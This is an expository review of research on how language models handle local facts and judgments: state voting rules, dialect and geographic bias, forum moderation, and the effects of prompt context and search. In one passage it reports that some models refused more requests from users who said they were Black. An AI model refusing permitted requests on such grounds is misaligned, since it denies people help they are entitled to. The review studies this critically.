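Two audits tested more recent systems on American voting rules, which vary by state. These are comparatively easy local questions because many organisations publish the answers. For *AI and Elections* (2026), States United, a nonpartisan group that works on elections, tested ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google search. It collected 497 responses in six states in autumn 2025 and another 402, mostly about three of those states, in January and February 2026. Researchers checked the answers against official state election sites.

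In the first round, 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error, and in the second round none did. The improvement is hard to interpret because the rounds covered different states and questions. The first round's questions covered only how to register and when the primary and general elections were, while the second added subjects such as voting by mail and the names of candidates. Google also began replacing many of its written summaries with lists of links during the second round, which left fewer answers that could contain an error such as a wrong deadline.

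Accurate answers were often incomplete. When States United asked who was running for governor, the written answers omitted declared candidates in 100% of cases for Arizona, 77.8% for Michigan and 44.4% for Pennsylvania. Arizona had at least nine candidates at the time, and others could still enter the race. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in 39.4% of its responses overall, but in 88.2% of those about where to find the nearest polling place.

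*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a more demanding audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models in ten states in June 2026, with web search available. For each state, the audit used 15 ordinary voters' questions in English and Spanish, seven the same everywhere and eight specific to the state. It also included five questions based on false or misleading claims, which the models usually refuted.

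In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were out of date and 6% were otherwise wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. In Spanish, the overall figure fell to 55%, mainly because more answers left out necessary details, even though the same state laws applied.

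Errors varied widely by state. 7% of answers about Georgia were outdated or wrong, compared with 16% for Pennsylvania and 28% for Ohio, apparently counting both languages. Ohio has slightly more people than Georgia, so population alone doesn't explain the differences. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute the weak results in Ohio, Arizona and North Carolina to layered rules and recent changes. About half the questions differed from state to state, so some states may also have received harder ones. Each model answered each question only once in each language, so small differences between states could be chance.

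The Arizona errors show how older text can outweigh a newer rule. If officials can't match the signature on a mail ballot, the voter has a few days after the election to confirm it. For elections with a federal office on the ballot, the limit used to be five business days, but a law covering 2024 to 2026 changed it to five calendar days. Every model except Gemini gave the old limit. Even with search, the models seem to have found or relied on pages describing the earlier law. Because calendar days include weekends, a voter who followed the old limit could miss the deadline.

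The models also gave more complete answers when asked directly about a rule. Utah asks voters to write four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the digits, and four of those explained the alternative. The models could describe the full rule, but they usually did so only if the voter already knew to ask about it.

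The difference between no errors in one audit and 12% outdated or wrong answers in the other is probably due more to the questions than to the models. States United mostly asked for basic facts, such as the date of an election, that many websites repeat. De la Fuente and colleagues asked about exceptions and procedures, in states they had chosen partly because the rules had recently changed.

Neither audit tested systems from 2024, so they can't measure improvement since the last presidential election. The only comparison over time covers the few months between States United's two rounds.

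### Places without tests

Researchers can measure a fall in accuracy only where someone has built a test. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 13,462 records of datasets for training and testing language systems. The records came from papers from the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional society, and were checked for explicit evidence of which countries each dataset represented. Of 197 countries, 39 had no datasets and 121 had ten or fewer. The United States, China, India, Britain and Germany accounted for 36.4% of all links between a dataset and a country.

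The gaps are larger for individual tasks. The team sorted the datasets into 30 tasks, such as translation and question answering, and found no datasets for 79.2% of country-task combinations. A country might therefore have a translation dataset but none that tests whether a model can answer questions about its laws.

These counts understate what exists. Only 18.2% of the records gave explicit evidence of a country, and many of the others may represent countries that their documentation doesn't name. When contributors searched more widely by hand, including on data-sharing sites and in regional archives, they found datasets for 192 countries. Nwatu and colleagues therefore treat a zero as a gap in documentation, not as proof that a country has no data. Still, a test that is hard to find is little more help than no test to someone choosing a model for use in that country.

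Even in the United States, tests tend to omit the least documented places. LocalBench draws its statistical questions from 180 counties, chosen from the 681, out of more than 3,100 nationwide, that had complete data on all 34 measures. Its other questions require a local Reddit forum or a news outlet in an existing collection. A county with patchy statistics, no active forum and no news outlet in that collection can't appear in the test, and models' answers about it are probably among the least accurate.

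## How inherited biases affect judgments of people, places and community rules

Changing a detail that should not affect a decision, such as a speaker's dialect or a district's name, can reveal bias in a model's judgment even when the model has all the relevant facts. This test works well for judgments of people because researchers can hold everything else constant. It is harder to apply to places, which differ in many relevant ways, and to online forums, where even moderators may disagree about the right decision.

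### Dialect in hiring and criminal cases

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested whether a person's dialect changes language models' decisions about them. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English (also called African American Language, which many quality filters score lower) with versions in standard American English that had the same meaning. In one pair, the tweets begin "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The team also used 2,000 tweets in each variety that did not match in meaning.

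Each prompt quoted one text and left the model to describe its author, for example "A person who says [text] tends to be". No prompt mentioned race. The researchers compared the probabilities of different continuations in twelve models, from small versions of GPT-2 to GPT-4.

With occupations as the possible continuations, the models linked African American English most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. Jobs more strongly linked to the dialect generally had lower prestige, although the link explained only about 19% of the variation in prestige. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In another test, where the prompt stated that the defendant had committed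 first-degree murder, the models had to choose between a life sentence and a death sentence. They chose death in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

The absolute rates mean little, because nobody should be convicted based on a tweet and the sensible answer is to decline. The differences between the dialects are informative because nothing in the cases justifies them. Some of the gap could come from what people wrote about, since these rates combine the matched and unmatched tweets, but Hofmann and colleagues report consistent results for the two sets. Further tests suggested that the gap was not simply due to a general bias against dialects or departures from standard English.

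*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. It tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study gave the models 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages, each in both varieties of English, and asked yes-or-no questions about them. On average, the models judged the writer of an introduction hireable 30.5 percentage points less often when it was in African American English. All 19 models showed this gap, and it was statistically significant in 14. Sixteen also rated these writers as less intelligent, and the average gap was 17.9 points.

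The largest gap, 77.4 points, was on whether a text had a professional tone. That question is partly about convention, so a model that correctly predicted the reactions of many American employers might also answer no. The gaps in hireability and intelligence are harder to defend. The study's 144,402 answers about dialect all come from the same 35 pairs of texts. Törnberg wrote the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so these versions may use those features more heavily than most people's writing does.

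A second experiment in the same study, which changed only the name in 211 short biographies, produced the opposite result for hiring. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 points, but 18 also rated them as less self-disciplined. An employer who checked a hiring system only by swapping names would conclude that it mildly favoured Black applicants, and would miss a much larger penalty for applicants who write in African American English.

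Employers also tend to compare applicants with each other, which can increase the bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 tweet pairs as Hofmann and colleagues. Three models rated the tweets on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, first one at a time and then with both versions of a tweet in one prompt. The gap between the dialects generally grew in the side-by-side test. For DeepSeek-V3, the average standardised difference rose by 52%.

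Naming the dialect in the prompt did not remove the bias. It widened the gap for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini in the side-by-side test, but narrowed it for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B when they rated tweets separately. The researchers also trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the bias on some traits and increased it on others, though the paper is inconsistent about which improved. The benefit was even less reliable when the model was given both versions together.

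### Rating and recommending places

Researchers can check some of a model's judgments of places against measured facts. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) gave five models the coordinates, address and nearby landmarks of places around the world and asked them to rate each place on various topics from 0.0 to 9.9. The ratings were good on topics with known answers. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with actual infant mortality and 0.76 with population density.

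The errors were fairly small but followed a pattern. The models ranked places in Africa and India too low for population density, and places in South and Southeast Asia too low for infant mortality. A health charity that used such rankings to decide where to build clinics would underestimate the population of some places or their need for care. It could avoid this by using published statistics instead.

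Manvi and colleagues then asked language models to rate the likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic of residents in different places. No reference data exist for these qualities, so an unbiased model should decline, give every place the same rating or vary its ratings at random. Instead, the ratings tended to be higher in places with higher infant survival rates, which the researchers used as a measure of living standards. For Gemini Pro, the correlation between infant survival and the ratings was 0.63 for morality and 0.67 for intelligence.

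GPT-4 Turbo appeared much less biased on some topics, but only in its written answers. The researchers also calculated an average rating from the probabilities the model gave to each possible first digit. The table shows how strongly both kinds of rating correlated with infant survival.

| Quality of residents | GPT-4 Turbo's written rating | Average from its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Likability | 0.39 | 0.56 |
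| Attractiveness | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Morality | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Work ethic | 0.47 | 0.66 |

A correlation measures how consistently ratings rise with living standards, not how much they rise. Some of the differences behind the right-hand column were only hundredths of a point, too small for a user to see. They could still matter to a program that ranks places by a model's probabilities, because even a tiny difference puts one place above another.

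These models are also old, and most people ask chatbots for advice about places, not ratings of their residents. *Unequal Opportunities* (Dudy, Tholeti and colleagues, 2025) examined which American cities and towns models recommend, and *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, 2026) summarises the result as a skew towards affluent areas. According to *Web search in Latin America* (2026), models favour high-income and already popular cities whether the user wants to travel, start a business or move. *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (2024) found that travel recommendations and stories also reflect economic inequality between places.

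Bias in such recommendations is harder to judge because there is no correct answer. A wealthy city may well be a better place to open a restaurant but a poor choice for someone who is moving because she can't afford her rent. A fair test would have to measure how well the recommended places suited the people who asked, rather than count how many of those places were wealthy cities.

Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, separated what models don't know from how they choose. They asked five models, including the recent GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to recommend restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of five American cities. For each neighbourhood, they used 320 invented users who differed in age, income, sex and whether they lived nearby. In one version the models answered from their own knowledge, and in the other they chose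 ten restaurants from a list of 100 real ones.

| | From the model's own knowledge | From a list of 100 real restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that matched no real local restaurant | 31.1% | 0.0% |
| Real restaurants never recommended to any of the 320 users | 94.2% | 41.5% |

Giving the models a list of restaurants stopped them from inventing any, so those errors came from missing knowledge. But the models still never chose 41.5% of the listed restaurants, and all five models passed over nearly a fifth. Random choice can't explain this, because a restaurant with a one-in-ten chance each time would almost certainly appear at least once in 320 answers.

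Chen and colleagues call this a failure to allocate attention fairly. The figure alone doesn't justify that description, because a critic who correctly recommended the same ten best restaurants to everyone would leave out 90%. The characteristics of the overlooked restaurants are better evidence. Models overlooked a larger share of restaurants in neighbourhoods with fewer Yelp reviews, even when the list included every restaurant. Median household income made no significant difference in either version. A simulation suggested that following the models' advice would move customers from chains to independent restaurants, the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce.

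The models showed skewed judgment more clearly in how they treated users. From the same list, they recommended restaurants to the highest-income users that were more than twice as expensive as those they recommended to the lowest-income users. Richer people can spend more, which could justify the difference, so the researchers repeated the test with the same generous budget for every user. The highest-income users still got restaurants that cost $13.30 more per transaction, so the models were also relying on assumptions about what rich and poor people like.

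### Forced choices and the clinic

A simpler way to test for regional bias is to describe two equal options and make the model choose. Gopinadh, Sindhu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 100 such prompts in *Regional Bias in Large Language Models*. One describes two equally talented football teams, from Spain and India, and asks who will win. Another asks whether to interview a candidate from India or one from the UK. All the examples in the paper tell the model to answer in one word.

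Each model's score was the share of prompts on which it chose a region, multiplied by ten. GPT-3.5 chose a region on 95 prompts and scored 9.5, the highest of the ten models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest score, 2.5, and GPT-4o scored 5.8. The paper appeared in January 2026, but the researchers ran the tests between July and September 2024, so none of the models is current.

The score measures how readily a model chooses, not which regions it favours. A model that chose at random on every prompt would score 10 without favouring any country. One that chose Britain over India on 25 prompts and declined the other 75 would score only 2.5, even though it favoured Britain every time it chose. Following the instruction to answer in one word also raises the score. The researchers could have measured preference by repeating each prompt with the countries swapped, as Bladon and Bent did for disputes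 between countries, and counting which country won.

Even a well-designed forced choice would give limited information about the town official's decision between two plots for a clinic. The plots are never equal, and the official can ask for reasons. Suppose the facts favour the plot in the poorer district by an amount e, measured in log-odds, and the model's bias against that district is b. The probability that the model recommends the plot is then

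P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e − b))).

When two plots are equally good, e is zero, so the model's choices between them measure the bias b. If b is 0.5, the model picks the poorer district's plot 38% of the time instead of 50%. When the facts strongly favour that plot, with e at 3, the same bias only lowers the figure from 95% to 92%. When the facts favour it slightly, with e at 0.4, the figure falls from 60% to 48%. In that last case, a model that always gives its most probable answer would recommend the other plot every time. So a preference between equal options could change the outcome when one plot is only slightly better, which is also when an official is most likely to want advice.

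The formula assumes that the bias is a fixed amount, added after the model has weighed the facts. A model might instead give less weight to a long bus journey when the passengers are poor. That bias would not appear in a choice between equal plots, because both journeys would be the same length. Bladon and Bent found that letting models give reasons before choosing can also change the bias.

The official can run a more direct test by swapping the district names in the real files. She could also vary the number of residents within reach of one plot, under each name, until the recommendation changes. If the plot needs 4,000 residents to be recommended under the wealthier district's name and 4,600 under the poorer district's, the poorer district's name puts it at a disadvantage equal to 600 residents. This gives the council a figure it can understand, which a score on a ten-point scale doesn't.

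Swapping district names won't detect every bias. A model may have no information about a small town's districts, but phrases such as "public housing" can still bring in stereotypes. Removing those phrases would also remove relevant information, because poverty affects how much a district needs a clinic. The official has to decide which facts should count, then check that the others don't change the answer. Kondapally and colleagues' results suggest that she should also ask for a separate assessment of each plot, since comparing texts in one prompt increased dialect bias. Nobody appears to have tested whether comparing places in one prompt also increases bias.

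### Applying one forum's rules

Moderators often apply rules unrelated to insults or hatred. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), a study of how rules spread among Reddit's forums, lists rules about post formatting, banned topics and what members may post on "Microsoft Monday". It also found that the most common type of forum adopts a rule against harassment early and seldom moves away from it. A general test for toxic language may therefore cover much of the work in a typical forum, but it can't detect that a link to a member's seed shop breaks a gardening forum's rule against advertising.

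General and local norms can also lead to opposite judgments of the same comment. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) describes a comment that began "fellow europoor here" and joked about the writer's body fat. An automatic filter removed it because "europoor" was on a list of racist words. A human moderator later reversed the removal because the writer was plainly joking about being European. Another forum banned transgender topics, so a polite comment on the subject would pass a toxicity test but still break the forum's rule. The filter that enforced the ban was crude and removed one comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren".

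Alipour and colleagues collected 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 forums over five years. They gave six language models a forum's name, description and rules, along with one comment, and asked whether to approve or remove it. They treated the moderators' final decision as the correct answer and scored the models using macro-F1, which averages performance on the two outcomes. Half the test comments ended in approval and half in removal, so random guessing would score about 0.50.

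The best model, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had settled without a dispute. It scored about 0.51, hardly better than guessing, on cases where moderators had disagreed. GPT-5 Mini, another of the six models, did no better overall.

These scores probably understate what models could do in practice. The models were given a single comment, while a moderator can read the whole conversation and look up the member's history. Almost 40% of the comments in the logs were there because moderators had put an entire thread under review, so the reason for a removal might not be in the comment itself. The forums had also chosen to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial, so the gardening forum may well be easier for models to judge.

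*Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that several kinds of model consistently did better when they had information about which forum a comment came from. These included versions of a safety classifier that otherwise used only general definitions of toxicity. But giving ChatGPT the forum's official rules as well as its name brought no further improvement. The study found that the criteria moderators apply often can't be worked out from the posted rules, as with the gardening forum's ban on self-promotion.

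Training a model on a community's posts would teach it more of the community's norms, but also its prejudices. In *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, Wald and Pfahler (2023) trained copies of a small model on text from six communities, including an investors' forum, a Christian forum and a Muslim one. The copies showed different kinds and degrees of bias against the groups named in the prompts. A model that perfectly matched the past decisions of a forum's moderators would also copy any unfairness in them.

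General biases can affect local decisions too. In Törnberg's study, 18 of the 19 models labelled messages as toxic more often when they were in African American English, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. A forum that used one of these models to enforce a fair rule against abuse could still remove posts by speakers of the dialect more often.

### Why unbiased statements and unequal decisions coexist

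Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models directly about African Americans. GPT-4 produced adjectives such as "intelligent" and "brilliant". When it was given text in African American English that did not mention race, its strongest associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

Training on human preferences seems to widen this difference. The team compared GPT-3, trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, trained with it. The table gives the average favourability of the models' top adjectives, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

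| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Given text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The direct answers became much more favourable from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, while the associations with the dialect hardly changed. The two models may differ in ways other than human feedback, so the comparison doesn't prove that feedback caused the change. Larger models also processed the dialect better than smaller ones but had stronger negative associations with it.

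This is probably because developers can correct only the bias they notice. A person who grades a model's answers will mark down an insult to African Americans. But if the model calls one job applicant unsuitable, that judgment looks plausible on its own. The bias appears only when someone compares the answer with the model's answer to the same application in standard English. A grader who never sees the comparison has no reason to reward one answer over the other. Under the reinforcement learning formula given earlier, answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had in the base model, so the base model's association with the dialect remains.

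Törnberg's hiring results fit this explanation. Swapping names on job applications is a well-known test for discrimination, and models now slightly favour minority names. Few people test for dialect, which models still penalise. Törnberg could not inspect the companies' training, though, so the explanation is an inference from the pattern of results.

Post-training may add to the problem. Developers often use a reward model, a program that imitates human graders, to score answers during reinforcement learning. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American Language than on mainstream white English, and frequently gave the dialect lower scores. A model trained with such rewards could learn to treat the dialect as a sign of lower quality.

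Models can also respond differently to a stated identity than to dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) report that two open models refused more requests when users said they were Black, but hardly any when the request was written in dialect. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers wrote the dialect requests themselves and changed their tone as well as their grammar. The result still suggests that safety training makes models react strongly to particular words.

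Training can change a model's response to a question about African Americans while leaving its response to a tweet in African American English much the same. Hofmann and colleagues describe the models as having learned to hide their racism, which implies an intention that the experiments don't establish. Either way, asking a model whether it is biased, or reading what it writes about equality, is no substitute for testing the decisions it is used to make.

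### Comparing models with human decision-makers

People discriminate too, so evidence of bias in a model doesn't show whether it would make fairer decisions than the person it replaces. Hofmann and colleagues cite experiments in which landlords discriminated against callers based only on their voices. Researchers would have to give the same cases to the model and to people to find out which is fairer.

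Hofmann and colleagues compared the models' associations with surveys from 1933 to 2012 that asked Americans which traits they associated with African Americans. They concluded that the models' hidden stereotypes were more negative than any ever recorded in people. But the survey participants answered a direct question about race, while the models responded to text in African American English. People might also have judged an unnamed speaker of the dialect more negatively than they were willing to judge African Americans in a survey. These differences cast doubt on the claim that the models are worse than people, but not on the finding that they penalise the dialect.

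A fair comparison would give people and models the same information and options. A model that must convict or acquit is at a disadvantage against a judge who can ask for more evidence. The people should also be those who would otherwise make the decision. For the clinic, that means giving town officials the same two files, with the district names swapped for half the officials, and measuring how much the names change their choices.

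For forum rules, the comparison also has to allow for disagreement among moderators. In Alipour and colleagues' logs, about one in seven moderation actions belonged to a disputed case. In many of these cases, people were correcting automatic filters, and the paper's figures for how many disputes involved only people are hard to reconcile. The best measure would be how often a second moderator from the same forum, seeing only what the model sees, reaches the same decision as the first. If two moderators agree on 80% of posts, a model that agrees with them on 78% is almost as consistent as a second moderator, but would look much worse than it is if compared with 100%.

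What a language model is compared with also matters for recommendations. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of restaurant recommendations, cites a study in which a language model favoured popular items less than a conventional recommendation program did, but also evidence that models favour global brands over local ones. A neighbourhood café that a chatbot never mentions may or may not do better in an ordinary search.

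Besides the average size of the bias, it also matters whether towns share the same bias. If 50 towns each rely on their own officials, some officials may favour wealthy districts and others poor ones, so some of these errors will cancel out across the region. If all 50 use the same model, its bias will push every close decision in the same direction. Using several models may not solve this, because the five in Chen and colleagues' study all overlooked many of the same restaurants. A model could therefore be less biased than the average official and still leave the region's poorer districts with fewer clinics.

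## What supplying local context in the prompt does and does not correct

Users can add local context to a prompt without retraining the model. A tenant can name her state, a moderator can paste the forum's rules, and a town official can attach the files on both plots. Whether this helps depends on which of the three failures caused the error, because some context only identifies the place, while other context supplies the rule itself.

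### How text in the prompt changes an answer

The text in a prompt affects the probability of every token that follows it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, cites research that found some model components mostly recall trained facts, while others mostly carry over information from the prompt. When the prompt contradicts a trained fact, these components push towards different answers.

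Naming Texas in the prompt gives that state nearly all the weight in the average described earlier, which can repair knowledge not tied to a place. It doesn't change what the model has learned about Texas. If the model gives the correct answer, "30 days", a probability of only 70% when it is already certain of the state, naming Texas can't raise that probability. Pasting the statute can, because the prompt then contains the number. This works even if the model never learned the rule. Skewed judgment is harder to correct by adding context. For example, a clinic file can include the length of a patient's bus journey without showing how much weight the model should give it.

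### Language and place names

The weakest form of context is the language of the question, which a user may not think of as context. It affects the advice models give, as well as the choice of legal system that Wang and Suresh measured. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* gave models the same information about a friend's mental health in English and in Chinese. In English, the models judged the depression more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. Surveys of people have found a similar difference, so the models may be reflecting a difference in norms. But someone who speaks both languages would get different advice about the same friend without knowing why.

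A place name is a much clearer signal, though naming the country was often not enough for the small models in the MAPLE experiments. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) tested two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on income limits for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. The 153 questions covered the limits for pregnant women, infants and parents in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Each question named the state and defined the exact figure wanted. Each model answered twice, without search and with little or no reasoning.

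The models gave the right limit in 48% to 68% of answers about pregnant women and infants, and in 21% to 28% of answers about parents. GPT gave another state's current limit both times for 25 of the 153 questions, and Claude did so for 10. For example, when asked about infants in New Mexico, GPT gave New York's limit of 405% of the federal poverty level.

Counting such errors is difficult because many states share a limit and limits change. Claude's answer of 41% for parents in Oklahoma matches both Iowa's current limit and Oklahoma's limit from 2018. Feng therefore first checked each wrong answer against the named state's past values. Without that check, the counts would have been 47 for GPT and 37 for Claude. Outdated values were the most common repeated error on the questions about parents.

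Even the lower counts don't prove that the models had learned a limit and attached it to the wrong state. The 51 places have only 30 to 36 different values for each limit, so a plausible guess will often match one of them. Feng also tested whether models tended to give limits they had learned for one state as answers for others, and found no significant evidence of this, though the test could have missed a moderate effect. Either way, these users had already named their state and would still need the current table of limits to get a reliable answer.

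### Side effects of naming a location

Many services automatically add the user's location to every prompt. That would help with the deposit question, but it also affects answers unrelated to location. Col and Chan measured this by giving five models 100 general requests, once for each of 193 countries. The requests included writing a metaphor about time and plotting an action film. When told that the user was in Kiribati, one model compared time to "a tide in Kiribati".

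Without a location in the prompt, the models mentioned the country in at most 0.04% of answers. With a short user profile placed before the request, the rate ranged from 9.3% for GPT-5-nano to 22.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. With the country in the system prompt instead, it ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 21.6% for Llama. Using both raised Llama's rate to 31.7%. All five models were most likely to mention the location when it was in Oceania.

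Col and Chan describe Llama's increase as 793-fold, which is accurate but reflects the tiny starting rate more than any harm. An Australian user may welcome a mention of Sydney in a film storyline. The count is also a lower limit in one respect, because it includes only explicit place names and misses changes in tone or assumptions. Those changes matter more for the clinic, since a model that has been told the official's town might bring in regional associations irrelevant to either plot.

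Giving the location as "Unknown" in the profile did not fully remove the effect, and Llama's rate was still 0.5% to 2.9%, depending on the method. Some of its answers treated the word as a place, with phrases such as "the kingdom of Unknown", so part of this increase may be copying. A developer can avoid the problem by omitting the location field when it is empty and adding the location only to questions whose answers depend on it.

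### Asking the model to answer as a local would

Cultural prompting means telling a model to answer as a person from a particular country. This goes further than naming a place, because it asks the model to adopt that country's norms. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested it on eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They used a 24-question survey about work and values that the psychologist Geert Hofstede's group designed to compare countries. Each model completed the survey 50 times per country.

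The survey produces scores on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. Luther and Brown measured a model's distance from a country by adding up the differences between their scores:

distance = Σ |model's score − country's score|,

where the sum runs over the six dimensions. Without an instruction, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. The table shows how the instruction changed the eight models' combined distance from the country it named.

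| Country named in the instruction | Change in distance from that country |
|---|---|
| India | −22.3% |
| Japan | −19.1% |
| China | −17.2% |
| United States | −13.2% |
| Iran | +3.5% |
| France | +13.6% |

When told to answer as locals, seven of the eight models moved closer to the local scores overall, while Llama 3.1 moved further away. When told to answer as French people, all eight models gave answers closer to American scores than to French ones, by an average of 72 points. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 changed their answers the most from country to country but were not among the closest to the local scores, apparently because they changed them too much. Telling a model to answer as a local can therefore replace an American default with an exaggerated idea of another country.

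The distances depend heavily on a few questions. Under the survey's formulas, a one-point change in the average answer to a single question shifts a dimension by 25 to 40 points, so two or three questions could account for the whole French result. The study also provides little evidence about differences within a country. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Mitigating Cultural Bias Against Arabs and Muslims* (2025), a review of earlier work, likewise reports that the benefit of cultural prompting varies considerably between cultures and types of bias.

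Such instructions also can't supply facts. They work only as far as the model has already learned how people in that place write and think, and for a small town it may have learned almost nothing. Similarly, the instruction to write in British English reduced American phrasing in the larger models but didn't eliminate it.

### What search adds

Search can bring in facts that a model never learned. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for government information. Experts chose 576 official web pages from the United States, Canada and Australia, divided equally among federal, state or provincial, and local government. Claude Opus 4.6 used the pages, which covered public safety, the economy, health and social protection, to write questions about matters such as fees, deadlines and eligibility. Two researchers checked every question, leaving 4,097.

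Each question had eight options, one or more of them correct, and a model had to choose exactly the right set. The ten models could search up to three times, with several queries each time, and open at most ten pages. Five people answered 150 of the same questions with ordinary search engines and no time limit.

The five human volunteers averaged 92.67%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78.28% on the full set and 77.33% on the questions the volunteers answered. GPT-5.4 came second with 72.88%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was last with 45.45%. The researchers knew the volunteers, so the volunteers' average shows what careful searchers can achieve and probably overstates what most residents would manage.

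The models' average accuracy fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 62.6% on state or provincial ones and 56.7% on municipal ones. Accuracy varied less between countries, from 63.4% for the United States to 59.1% for Canada. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell by 22.5 points from federal to municipal questions, while GPT-5.4's rose by 1.9. One likely reason is that GPT-5.4 searched more often where its own knowledge was probably weakest, on 93.3% of municipal questions compared with 40.4% of federal ones. Search frequency can't be the whole explanation, since Haiku searched on almost every question at every level.

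Letting models search raised their accuracy by an average of 10.0 points over answering from parametric knowledge alone. The gain was about 23 points for Mistral Large 3 but only about 5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which already scored around 73% without search. A simpler method, in which software searched once using the exact question and pasted in the top three results, added less than one point, probably because the model could not reword the query and try again after a poor result. LocalBench's mixed results with search are consistent with this explanation, since the benefit depends on whether a search finds the right document.

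Liu and colleagues then looked for the cause of every wrong answer. They asked each question again with search switched off and the correct government page in the prompt. If the model still answered incorrectly, they classed the error as a comprehension failure. If it answered correctly, they checked the record of the first attempt to see whether the model had searched and whether it had found that page.

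| What went wrong in the first attempt | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The model did not search | 34.5% |
| It searched but did not find the right page | 37.6% |
| It found the right page but still answered wrongly | About a quarter |
| It answered wrongly even when given the page | 2.3% to 4.8%, depending on the model |

The first two rows account for 72.1% of the errors. Liu and colleagues attribute these to retrieval rather than to gaps in parametric knowledge, but the two explanations overlap, because a model that didn't search and answered wrongly also lacked the knowledge or failed to recall it. The classification is more useful for showing what would fix an error, which in most cases was getting the right page into the prompt.

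The small share in the last row is a best case because the team wrote each question so that a single page answered it, whereas a tenant's question may need a statute, a lease and a city ordinance. The team also repeated only the questions that a model had got wrong, so the test doesn't show whether supplying the page would have made any right answers wrong.

In one remaining error, GPT-5.4 had the Australian government's page on childcare subsidies. The page explains that a secondary-school child who needs supervision may qualify if they are 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. GPT-5.4 repeated both conditions correctly, then chose the option for any child aged 13 to 18 who needs supervision. A user who read only the final choice would have been misled, but could have spotted the mistake by reading the explanation too.

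### When the supplied text contradicts what the model learned

Models usually follow the governing text when a user supplies it directly. Jeripity Venkata showed five models one false sentence about a fact, such as who directed a film, then asked about that fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first gave their own answers and then saw the same sentence presented as a new source that disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

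In that second version, models were more likely to keep their original answer when the fact was well known. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence 84.6% of the time for obscure subjects but 53.8% for popular ones. The popular answer to the deposit question is probably California's. A Texan who asks first, gets "21 days" and then pastes the Texas statute may therefore have more trouble getting the right answer than one who puts the statute in her first message. Statutes are more convincing than single made-up sentences, so the risk may be smaller in practice, but she can easily start a new conversation with the statute included.

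The wording of the request matters even more. When Jeripity Venkata told models to use their own knowledge, they followed the supplied sentence in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, but nearly all followed it when told to use only the document.

Since the supplied sentences were false, these high rates also show how easily a bad page can mislead a model. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no fixed rule about which source to trust can be right everywhere. They score a correct answer +1, a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0. If the supplied text is right with probability π, the average score of any fixed rule is

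S(π) = π S(1) + (1 − π) S(0),

where S(1) is its score when the text is right and S(0) its score when the text is wrong. A model that always follows the text scores 2π − 1. A model that always relies on memory, and is right with probability m, scores 2m − 1. Following the text is therefore better whenever π is greater than m.

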